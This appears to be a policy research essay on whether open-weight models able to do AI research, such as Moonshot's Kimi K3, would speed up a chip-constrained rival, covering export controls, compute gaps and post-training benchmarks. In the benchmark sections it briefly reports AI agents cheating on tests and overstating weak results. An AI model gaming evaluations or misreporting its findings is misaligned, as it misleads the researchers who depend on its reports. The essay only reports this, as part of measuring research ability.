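# Open-weight models that can do AI research: what their release passes to a rival short of chips

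## Open-weight models, chips and the argument in five premises

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Training such a model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and whoever downloads it does not have to repeat that work. Models have also begun to do part of the work of machine-learning research, such as writing code and running trials. If future open models do this well, a release would supply research labor as well as a finished model. That would matter most to a compute-constrained rival, meaning a developer with skilled staff but far fewer advanced chips than the leading laboratories. Could such a developer use a release to make faster progress at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time, released or not? China's AI developers, under US chip export controls, are the usual example,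 but the reasoning applies to any developer short of chips.

### Weights and the three uses of compute

The parameters of a language model, or weights, are the numbers it uses to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a stretch of text. Training adjusts the weights over trillions of tokens of example text until the predictions are good. Kimi K2, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them to process each token, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. When training ends, the weights stop changing. They are stored in files that are very large but as easy to copy as any others.

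Most leading US developers keep their weights private and sell access to models on their own servers, where they can log requests, refuse them or close a customer's account. People who have the weights don't need that access. They can run the model offline on their own machines, study its architecture (the layout of the network) and train it further on their own data. Luong counts over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that nobody can recall weights once they are published, or track where modified copies have gone.

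An open-weight release usually omits the training data and the code, which a fully open-source release would include. The recipient therefore gets a working model but has to infer much of the method from the model itself or from any technical report released with it.

In AI, "compute" means both computation and the chips that perform it. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model. Experimental compute goes into trial runs, most of them far smaller, which test whether a new architecture, data mix or training method should be used in the final run. Inference compute goes into running the finished model, whether to answer customers or to do research. Largely the same chips can do all three jobs, so when a developer has a limited stock, using more for one leaves fewer for the others. A release saves the recipient only the compute already used to train that model (its embodied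 compute). The recipient still needs compute to generate every token and to run every experiment the model proposes.

### Efficiency multiplied by compute

Developers have long relied on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably as its parameters, data and training compute grow. But Luong notes that each new generation needs ever more compute for incremental gains.

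Better methods are the other way to improve a model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches last year's result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. The developer can take the gain as a cheaper model or, on the old budget, as a model that would formerly have cost twice as much. The usual shorthand multiplies the two factors and treats capability as rising with the product:

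effective training compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

On this formula, a rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute needs methods ten times as efficient to match the leader. The gap in compute can be larger. For 2025, Luong puts xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations of training compute and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25, a factor of about 33. The formula is a simplification, since data quality also matters and some methods help only at large scale, but it shows that research contributes by making methods more efficient, without adding chips. A developer's research capacity is how fast it can find such improvements, given its people, automated labor, knowledge and compute.

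Chinese laboratories already work hard on efficiency. In testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) attributes this largely to their lack of chips and describes their reliance on mixture-of-experts architectures, in which only part of the network works on each token. Some of the methods he lists, such as quantization (storing a model's numbers in a less precise format), mainly reduce the compute needed to run a finished model and do less for training. Efficiency gains also spread, so a method that helps a rival catch up may soon help the leader as well. Luong credits R1, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, with making large mixture-of-experts models popular among open models. DeepSeek did not invent the design, which is now standard at the frontier.

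### What the chip controls restrict

US export controls limit China's supply of compute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules, described the controls of October 2022 and October 2023 as restricting China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture advanced chips "critical for military advantage". To restrict manufacturing, the controls also cover chipmaking equipment. Chinese foundries cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, that print the finest circuits. According to Chan, they make advanced chips on older machines, with lower yields and at higher cost.

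The US has changed its export limits on finished chips several times. By November 2026 it allowed limited shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China under licence and barred the newer Blackwell generation, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its AI chips from abroad* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent time on Blackwell chips in Southeast Asian data centers, because the controls did not cover remote use. A rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 restricts this practice. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives large amounts of computing access to companies headquartered in China, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The threshold is low, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips by a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's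 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row* that compute rented through remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. How much of that access remains will depend on licensing decisions and enforcement. By contrast, Cheung and Wang observe that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights once a developer has published them.

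### How wide the gap is

The most often quoted figure is for spending. Luong, drawing on Bloomberg Intelligence, gives at least $350 billion of AI capital expenditure in 2025 by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, against less than $40 billion by China's major cloud providers, a ratio of roughly nine to one. But the Chinese total covers Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime and Kingsoft Cloud, and leaves out ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance spent about $25 billion that year, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion in AI push* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Including ByteDance lowers the ratio to between five and six to one. In a footnote, Luong also gives a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China as a whole, which would bring the ratio below four to one.

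The same four US companies have said they plan to spend up to $725 billion in 2026. World Journal's *中美科技巨頭AI投資風格大不同 中企主要投向硬體* cites a Bloomberg calculation that puts spending by China's leading internet companies at nearly $66 billion, 77% more than in 2025. This total, too, seems to exclude ByteDance, which The Straits Times reported was discussing as much as $70 billion. The ratio of US to Chinese spending is therefore about eleven to one without ByteDance and a little over five to one with it, much as it was a year earlier.

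These sums are still changing. Tencent alone spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars, Anxieties about Profit Payback Also Mount*. A dollar also buys different things in the two countries. Data centers cost much less to build in China, which narrows the real gap, but the controls widen it by keeping the best chips off the Chinese market at any price.

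Chip counts avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing capacity, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The estimate appears in its running collection *Geopolitics of AI*. Ownership is even more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than that of any one of the top US cloud companies. That figure excludes capacity rented abroad and smuggled chips.

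Smuggling is probably the largest unknown. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. (A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, so the measure overstates chips that fall well short of their peak in practice.) Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI compute at the median estimate and most of it at the top of the range.

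China's own chip production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

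National compute totals are only a rough guide to what one developer can do. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute does not go to frontier laboratories, and a government or a large company could in principle concentrate a small national stock on a single project. It is also hard to say how far the shortage sets Chinese models back. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of US compute and was two years behind as a result. Chan puts the lag of China's best models at "several months or more". He says efficient methods, smuggled chips, overseas compute and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) have kept the gap small. If Chan's estimate is closer to the truth, Chinese laboratories were making up for much of their hardware deficit before automated researchers could have contributed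 a great deal.

### What NTIA argued in 2024

The worry that open weights could undercut the chip controls predates the prospect of automated research. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report on open models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), states it clearly. If countries of concern could download American models, NTIA wrote, they "would not need to make the same investments in semiconductors and other hardware" to field models of similar performance. Companies there could spend the savings on products and marketing, and governments could spend theirs on training people or on other technologies.

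NTIA added that developers could learn about architecture and training techniques from open models and use what they learned to improve their later work. For example, it said, leading laboratories had already built models with capabilities similar to those of Meta's Llama 2, based on its architecture and training process. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had told the agency that Chinese laboratories were among those learning from Llama in this way.

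NTIA said the marginal risk of open models to military and intelligence research was "unknown", as was the extent to which US open models support AI development in countries of concern. Part of its 2024 assessment is also out of date, namely that many US open models were more advanced than most closed models from other nations. Cheung and Wang note that by 2025 downloads of Chinese open models had overtaken those of American ones. A Chinese laboratory now gains little from a US release unless the released model is better than the models it already has.

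The hardware saving is also limited. A download gives the recipient one model, at the level its developer had reached, and the next model still needs a training run. NTIA describes the released model as something for human researchers to use, study and build on. The argument later came to include automated research labor, meaning copies of the model that do research in place of those people or alongside them. This labor is distinct from insight, the knowledge of how to build better models, but it can produce insight. With it, a one-time saving could become a lasting increase in how fast the rival improves its methods.

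### The five premises

Put in full, the argument that a release could speed up a compute-constrained rival needs all of the following.

1. Released models will do a substantial share of AI research. A model that only drafts code for a human to check would save the rival some time. The argument needs models that can carry real research tasks through, and it needs developers to publish them.

2. More research labor speeds progress even when experiments are scarce. Ideas in machine learning need testing, and tests take chips. If experimental compute is what holds the rival back, extra researchers may only lengthen the queue. Economists express the point through the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input, here labor, can stand in for another, here compute.

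3. The rival can run that labor on the chips it has. The weights cost nothing to copy, but an automated researcher uses inference compute for as long as it works, and those chips are then not available for experiments or training.

4. Faster research becomes progress relative to the leader. The rival's algorithmic efficiency has to grow faster than the leader's, and by enough to offset any further growth in the leader's advantage in chips. The leader will have automated researchers too, quite possibly better ones that it has not released.

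5. The release supplies capacity the rival would otherwise lack. Only the difference between the world with the release and the world without it counts, and in the world without it the rival may have a model of its own, another developer's open model or paid access to a closed one.

The conclusion can be doubtful even if each of the five premises is likely. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about a third. This calculation is crude because most of the premises are matters of degree. Models may do a fifth of the research or nine tenths of it, and a rival may have chips for a hundred automated researchers or for a hundred thousand. If each premise held only partly, the rival would still get some acceleration, but perhaps too little to notice.

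A senior engineer at Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of open models, raised two of the weak points with Cheung and Wang. The engineer argued that publishing China's most advanced weights changes little for Chinese security, because most recipients lack the compute to run the models at a threatening scale, and the one country that has it, the United States, already has stronger models. A US release to a Chinese rival would reverse the positions. The rival would have some compute, though much less than the leader, and its own models would probably be somewhat weaker than the best American ones. The release's value would then depend on how many copies the rival could run and how much better they were than the models it already had.

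## What a released model passes on: compute, labor and insight

The number of copies a rival can run limits only part of what it gains from a release. The rival also skips an expensive training run, and its engineers can study the design without running the model. These gains differ in how long they last and whether the rival needs chips to benefit from them.

### A saving, a flow and a body of knowledge

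Embodied compute covers the model's final training run, but not the trial runs used to develop the model or any final run that failed. The recipient saves this compute only once, however many times it downloads the model.

The saving also shrinks as methods improve. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch post for its largest model, reports about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the company's earlier model K2. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, this means that K3's methods reach the same validation loss (the prediction error on text kept out of training) with about 2.5 times less computation. A laboratory that had mastered those methods could match K2's loss with about 40% of the compute that went into K2, so K2's weights would save it only that much.

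Automated research labor is a flow, like the work of employees, and has to be measured per day or per month. Roughly:

research tasks completed per day = (inference compute per day ÷ compute per attempt) × share of attempts that succeed

If the inference compute is zero, so is the labor, however much the model cost to train.

Insight does not run out or need renewing. Any number of laboratories can use the same design repeatedly, although training a model with it still takes compute.

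Some of the insight a recipient gets from a release is written down, in the architecture, the technical report, the training tools and the kernels (low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip). An engineer can read all of this without running the model. The rest is research know-how that the model learned in training, such as how to diagnose an unstable run or speed up a kernel. Nobody can read this know-how off the weights, so the recipient has to run the model to get it. Once someone publishes a result the model produced, though, others can read it without needing any chips.

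### What Moonshot published with Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, about three times as many as K2. K3 is a useful case because the company released far more than the weights. *Kimi K3*, an independent inventory of the release by Diogenes / Oratis, lists six engineering repositories besides the model and its 47-page technical report.

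| Item | What it is | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.56 terabytes of trained parameters | Embodied compute; also labor and know-how, once chips run the model |
| Configuration and model code | The layout of the network and the program that runs it | Written insight |
| Technical report | An account of the architecture, training and infrastructure | Written insight |
| FlashKDA | Kernels for K3's main type of attention layer | Written insight, in the form of working software |
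| MoonEP | A library that spreads the work of a mixture-of-experts model evenly over many chips | Written insight, in the form of working software |
| AgentENV | A system of isolated virtual machines in which models practise tasks | Written insight, in the form of working software |
| MiniTriton and nano-kpu | A compiler for GPU programs and a small chip design, both written by K3 | Results of K3's own labor, now written insight |

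The software tools contain many hours of engineers' work as well as knowledge. They belong with insight because anyone can copy them for free and use them without K3. MoonEP comes with a proof that if a developer spreads E experts (the parts of the network that take turns working on tokens) over R processors, each processor needs at most E/R spare copies of experts to balance the load exactly, according to Neurohive. Moonshot created about 51 million AgentENV virtual machines while training and testing K3, and a rival could use the same system to train its own model.

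MiniTriton and nano-kpu are examples of know-how turned into written insight. K3 had to run to produce them, but an engineer can now study both without it. Diogenes / Oratis note that the repositories are labeled as demonstrations, so their practical value may be small. Moonshot's account of its own kernels matters more for the argument about research labor. The company says that late in K3's development an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimization, though its launch post gives no breakdown of the work. In a later test, K3 cut the running time of one of its own kernels from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* points out that it also cut the running time of DeepSeek's sparse attention kernel by 55.1%. K3 does not use that kernel, so an engineer could not have found the improvement by studying K3's architecture.

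The repositories carry standard open-source licences, but the weights have a stricter one. A company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement to sell K3 as a cloud service, according to Interconnected, a technology newsletter. That clause does not affect a laboratory that runs the model for its own research.

The compute embodied in K3's weights was the first part of the release to lose value. Moonshot published the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*), 100 days after K3 came out. A rival choosing a model to run would now probably start from the newer one, but the balancing proof and the kernels are as useful as before.

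### What the weights leave out

An outsider can learn a good deal from a model's weights and configuration file. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes K3's attention layout using only the configuration file. Of its 93 layers, 24 use full attention, in which each token can draw on every earlier token. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary. The same paper mentions a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that its developer had only previewed. Outsiders knew nothing about that model's attention layout.

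A configuration file lists design choices but not the reasons for them. For example, K3 limits how fast Kimi Delta Attention discards old content. At each token, the mechanism shrinks the old content of its summary by some factor. To process tokens in blocks, the chip has to divide by the product of these factors, and if that product is close to zero, the result is too large for the 16-bit number format. Moonshot's earlier design avoided this problem with a slow special procedure. K3 instead keeps the factor above e^−5 per token. Over a block of 16 tokens, the divisor therefore stays above e^−80 and the result below e^80, or about 5 × 10^34. The format can hold numbers of that size, so the chip's fast matrix units can do all of the computation.

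Someone inspecting the model's code could find the limit of −5, but without the report they would have to work out what it was for and that it made the slow procedure unnecessary. Diogenes / Oratis describe the gain in hardware use as an order of magnitude.

Other findings would be even harder to recover from finished weights. Moonshot found that lowering the learning rate smoothly, a schedule called cosine decay, worked better than holding it steady and dropping it late. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustments made during training. The company also trained nine specialist versions of K3 and merged their abilities into the model it published. Anyone with only the merged model would have trouble telling that the specialists had existed.

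Even the report leaves a lot out. Moonshot kept its training data private and described only how it collected them, so Neurohive judged that nobody outside the company could reproduce the training pipeline from scratch. Technical reports also tend to focus on the ideas that worked. A list of failed ideas could save a rival just as many trials, but laboratories seldom publish one.

### How laboratories pool their experiments

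Other laboratories can use a published result without repeating the experiments behind it. For example, the two learning-rate schedules work best with different settings, so Moonshot searched for good settings for each before comparing them. A laboratory that trusts the finding can skip both searches and perhaps run one small check. Moonshot also found that it could train K3's image-processing component from scratch. Starting from a ready-made image model, the usual practice, made training less stable and did not improve scores. Other developers can now consider dropping the ready-made model, though Diogenes / Oratis caution that a result at K3's scale may not carry over to small models.

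Chinese laboratories have built on each other's results in this way for several model generations. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot described an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's. It also adopted Muon, a published optimizer (the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights), and added a fix for Muon's instabilities. K3 keeps a memory-saving form of attention from DeepSeek-V2 and refines DeepSeek-V3's way of balancing work among experts. Its method for merging the nine specialists comes from the DeepSeek V4 report, according to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026).

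The borrowing extends well beyond Moonshot and DeepSeek. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a separate family of open-source models, takes the depth, width and attention-head settings of three models directly from Alibaba's Qwen3 and follows DeepSeek's published expert design for two larger ones. By September 2026 researchers funded largely by European institutions had published *Complex KDA* (2026), a study of how to make Kimi Delta Attention more expressive.

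Pooling matters most to laboratories that have too little compute to run many experiments. Five laboratories, each with a fifth of the leader's experimental compute, could together learn as much as the leader does alone if they published everything, never repeated a trial and could use one another's results unchanged.

Real laboratories fall well short of this. A new architecture changes which settings work best, so Moonshot had to retune K3's batch size, learning rate, shape and ratio of data to parameters. A laboratory that adopts Kimi Delta Attention will have to do some of the same tuning. Results also arrive late. Epoch AI assumes in its accounting that firms spend a model's research compute several months before releasing it. And the leader can read all the published work while keeping its own results private.

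It is also uncertain how much of K3 was new to other strong laboratories. *Kimi K3*, from the Interconnects newsletter on open models, describes it as a case of scaling up known areas such as data, algorithms and architecture. If so, a rival that had kept up with published research would learn less from the release than the model's size suggests.

### Four recipients

A recipient with the weights and no suitable chips gets almost no labor. In July 2026 the newsletter Latent Space relayed the case of a user who got K3 running on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes of memory, at 16 seconds per token after some optimization. That is 5,400 tokens a day, or a few thousand words, far too few for a model that may have to read files, write code and correct its mistakes to finish a single task. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from giving people usable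 access to it. The laptop's owner has all of K3's embodied compute on disk but can do very little with it. They can use the written insight as well as anyone, at least until they want to train a model.

A laboratory with chips and only the research paper is in nearly the opposite position, because it receives no embodied compute and no labor. In the code repository *Kimi K3*, Rots (2026) rebuilt the architecture from Moonshot's report. His full-size configuration has 2.778 trillion parameters, against 2.78 trillion in the report, but the model he trained from end to end has about 20 million. He had to choose nine settings that the report's specification leaves open. He also rules out reproducing K3's benchmark scores, because Moonshot's data and in-house tests are not available. A laboratory with many chips could go much further than Rots, but it would have to gather its own data and pay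 for the whole training run.

It could still benefit a lot from what it does receive. Under the formula that multiplies algorithmic efficiency by training compute, a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency improves the next model as much as 2.5 times the training compute would. A laboratory whose methods were at K2's level would probably gain at most that much, because Moonshot credits part of the gain to better data recipes, which outsiders cannot copy exactly.

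With paid access, the customer gets labor without owning the model. Moonshot launched K3 at $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million tokens of output. The customer can use the model's research know-how while the model runs on the seller's chips, so paid access may be more useful than the weights to a rival short of chips. But the seller can change the model without notice, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, or cut customers off. OpenAI told NTIA that it had acted against state-affiliated groups that were using ChatGPT for cyber operations. Supply can also run out. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after K3's launch, which Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* attributes to a shortage of computing capacity. The customer also never receives the embodied compute, and at most rents it, if the token price covers part of the cost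 of training.

Finally, an open model could be excellent at office work and useless at research. Its embodied compute might be as large as K3's, and a company with enough chips could run thousands of copies to draft contracts or fill in spreadsheets. The company would get no research labor from them, because the share of research attempts that succeed would be close to zero. The release would also lack the know-how, but it might still contain valuable written insight, since a rival could use the same architecture and kernels to train a model that was good at research.

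Real models are less extreme, but their abilities are uneven. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that K3 scores slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. On CritPt, a set of research-level reasoning problems, K3 scores 23.4% and Sol scores 32.3%. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) also reports that K3 is well behind the frontier in mathematics and cybersecurity. A rival therefore needs to know how a model performs on research tasks in particular to estimate how much research labor its release would supply.

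### Is labor just embodied compute?

An economist might object that listing automated labor separately from embodied compute counts the same thing twice. A trained model is a kind of machine. The training run is the investment in building it, and the work it does is the return on that investment.

But the amount of compute embodied in a model does not determine what it can do. Two models with equal training compute can differ widely in research ability. K3's own development is close to a controlled example. Moonshot trained the nine specialists from one base model, covering three areas of work at three levels of reasoning effort each, and they ended up with different strengths. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* explains that developers train separate specialists because, when a single model is trained on many kinds of task at once, gains in one area often cause losses in another.

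Comparisons between companies support the same conclusion, though less firmly. In Moonshot's tests, K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both score 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but K3 scores 42% and GPT-5.5 scores 14% on SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks. Two models can evidently be equal in one ability and differ widely in another that matters more for research. However, the amount of compute that went into each is unknown, so the pair can't be used to show that equal training produced unequal ability.

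The objection is right that adding the full cost of training to the full value of the labor counts the same benefit twice. If a rival would otherwise have trained an equivalent model, the release saves it the training run, but it would have had the labor anyway. A rival that could not have trained one gains the labor but saves no training run.

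## How much AI research open models can do

A machine-learning project requires choosing a question, designing experiments that could answer it, writing the code, running and debugging it, and judging what the results show. An open-weight release supplies labor only for the tasks that the model can do. Over the past year open models have become good at writing, running and debugging code. Most of the evidence on the other tasks comes from closed models, which still do them unreliably.

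### Writing, running and debugging code

The most useful test for comparing open and closed models covers post-training, the stage where a developer takes a base model, which can only continue a text, and trains it to follow instructions and answer questions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to an agent, meaning a language model connected to software (a "harness") that lets it edit files, run commands and search the web. The agent receives a base model, a target test and ten hours on a single H100 chip. It has to find training data, write the training code and submit an improved model. It may not train on the test's own questions or submit a different model, and a run that breaks these rules gets the original base model's score. Each agent faces 28 tasks, which pair four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven tests ranging from competition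 mathematics to medical advice.

The overall score is a weighted average of the seven test results:

weight of a test ∝ 1 ÷ (score of the official models − score of the base models)

The official models are the versions that the developers post-trained themselves. The overall score gives more weight to tests on which this post-training added few points. The base models score 7.5% and the official models 51.1%.

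One run by Claude Opus 4.5 shows what the work involves. The task was to improve Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Gemma3-4B started with a score of zero. The agent found a coding dataset, wrote a filter to remove examples that matched the test and began training on about 203,000 examples. Training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete, so the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a shorter run. The new model failed to load until the agent downloaded a missing configuration file. It then solved 28.7% of the problems, and a last round of training raised the figure to 37.3%. The whole run took nine hours and twenty minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

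A score well above 7.5% is easier to reach than it looks, because the base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. A few worked examples in the prompt raise their score to 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought approaching the official models' scores would probably take harder methods, such as distillation from a stronger model or reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts and rewards the successful ones.

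Agents have trained models that beat the official versions on single tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma3-4B to score 89% on function calling (writing correct commands to other programs), while Google's version scored 67%. But the agent trained its model only for that test, while Google was building one for many uses.

### How open models compare with closed ones

In March 2026 the best open model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5, scored 13.9%, far behind the best closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 23.2%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 7.2%, no better than the base models before training. The harness explains part of the gap between open and closed models. Rank and colleagues ran the open models in OpenCode, which works with models from many developers, but ran most of the closed models in their own developers' harnesses. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's harness and 7.7% in OpenCode.

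Later open models do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions, compares the following scores.

| Model | Weights | Harness | PostTrainBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Codex | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | Claude Code | 32.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | Claude Code | 32.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | Claude Code | 31.7% |
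| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | Claude Code | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | Codex | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | OpenCode | 22.0% |

Two open models are now level with Opus 4.8 or very close to it, but the table leaves out some newer closed models. *Import AI 468*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Clark, gives 41.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, about ten points above K3. Both open and closed models have improved a great deal since March, when the best closed model led the best open one by nine points.

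K3's total also depends heavily on one test, function calling. The models K3 trained for it averaged 9.7%, against 94.4% for those trained by GPT-5.6 Sol. The test carries about 7.5% of the weight, so if K3 had matched Sol on it and its other results had stayed the same, K3 would have scored about 38% overall, more than Sol. The failure could be a real weakness or mostly bad luck. In March, Rank and colleagues found that function-calling results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 41 points for GPT-5.2. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

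A second set of scores looks better still for open models, but the comparison is uneven. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured 36.4% for the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 29.5% for GLM-5.2, also open, and 27.8% for GPT-5.5. They used a weaker chip than the official test requires. They also ran the two open models at maximum reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through before it acts, and GPT-5.5 at medium. The difference in effort is hard to correct for because higher effort can raise or lower a score. In the March tests, high effort raised GPT-5.3 Codex from 13.8% to 17.8% but lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max from 19.7% to 17.2%.

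The main experiment by Gao and colleagues matters more for the argument about releases, because they trained open models with little research skill to become better at research. They turned datasets from published papers and an existing test platform into 281 practice tasks. In each task, an agent has to improve a model's score. Frontier models worked on these tasks with extra guidance about common mistakes, such as leaving the wrong end-of-text setting in place, which made the trained model write without stopping. The researchers then threw out sessions in which the agent cheated, repeated these mistakes or failed to improve the model it was training. They split the remaining 324 sessions into 1,240 training examples.

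Training on these examples raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, from 13.1% to 29.95%, about level with GLM-5.2 under the same conditions. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 7.7% to 16.5%. A rival with modest resources could therefore raise a model's research score after its release. But the practice tasks closely resemble the test, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of research. The method also needed stronger models to produce the examples. It can help a developer catch up with those models, but the experiment gives no evidence that it could help one surpass them.

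### What the harness adds

A better harness raises GLM-5.2's score with no change to its weights. The model scores 31.7% in Claude Code and 39.0% in the harness that *TrainExplorer* describes, which puts it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

The new harness divides the work among several agents. Before any training, a planning agent searches a library of more than 300 papers on post-training and lists methods that might suit the task. One agent then proposes a change, a second writes and runs the code, and a third compares the result with an earlier run. Each round changes only one component, such as the data processing or the training method, so that the third agent can tell what caused any difference. In a test on the smallest base model, the full harness scored 37.8%. It scored 32.5% without the planning stage and 34.2% without the one-component rule.

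Much of this help is research discipline that people wrote into the software and that a competent graduate student would already have, such as reading the literature first and changing one thing at a time. GLM-5.2 could follow such a procedure but did not reliably do so unprompted.

Closed models gain from better harnesses too. Intology, a startup that wants to automate research and development, built one called Locus. Clark reports that Locus scored 44.7% on PostTrainBench with Claude Opus 5, against 34.1% for Opus 5 without a special harness. Intology says the PostTrainBench team verified its results and checked them for cheating. Intology also ran a version of the test without the usual limits on time and chips. On this version, Locus scored 51.6% and beat the official instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, using more than 4,000 H100-hours, against at most 280 for the full standard test. GLM-5.2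 scored 42.7% on the same version, less than two points behind Opus 4.8. Clark guesses that an agent will pass the official models' 51.1% on the standard test before the end of 2026.

Released weights may not come with a harness like Locus, so a recipient may have to build one. Models may be able to do some of that work. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, claims that its model M2.7 improved its own harness over more than 100 rounds before the company released the weights in April 2026. The GLM-5.2 scores show that a better harness can improve results a lot, but improving one without changing the model's parameters does not show that M2.7 could design or train its own successor.

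### Choosing questions and designing experiments

PostTrainBench sets the question and the measure of success, so it can't show whether an agent would choose a worthwhile question. Agents can choose their own methods, and their choices have been conservative. In the March tests, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second step. Agents typically wrote several versions of a training script, adjusting the data or settings each time.

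*TrainExplorer* calls this pattern strategy lock-in. An agent starts with a familiar method and refines it, even when another might work better. GLM-5.2 switched strategy 9.5% of the time in Claude Code and 37.5% of the time in the new harness.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much more open-ended work. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credits, further credits for chips and full access to the web. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers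 as they would a conference submission.

Both reviews were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help. Their hypotheses were reasonable, and their proposed directions closely matched those of the original authors. Originality received the best marks, 3 and 2 out of 4. The research went wrong when the agents tested their ideas. They used small datasets, assembled by hand or generated artificially, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings, even though tests that small may miss a real effect.

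Both agents also dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach over the next five days. They finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use the full budget. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness reproduced nearly all of these failures, so the choice of model or harness probably does not explain them.

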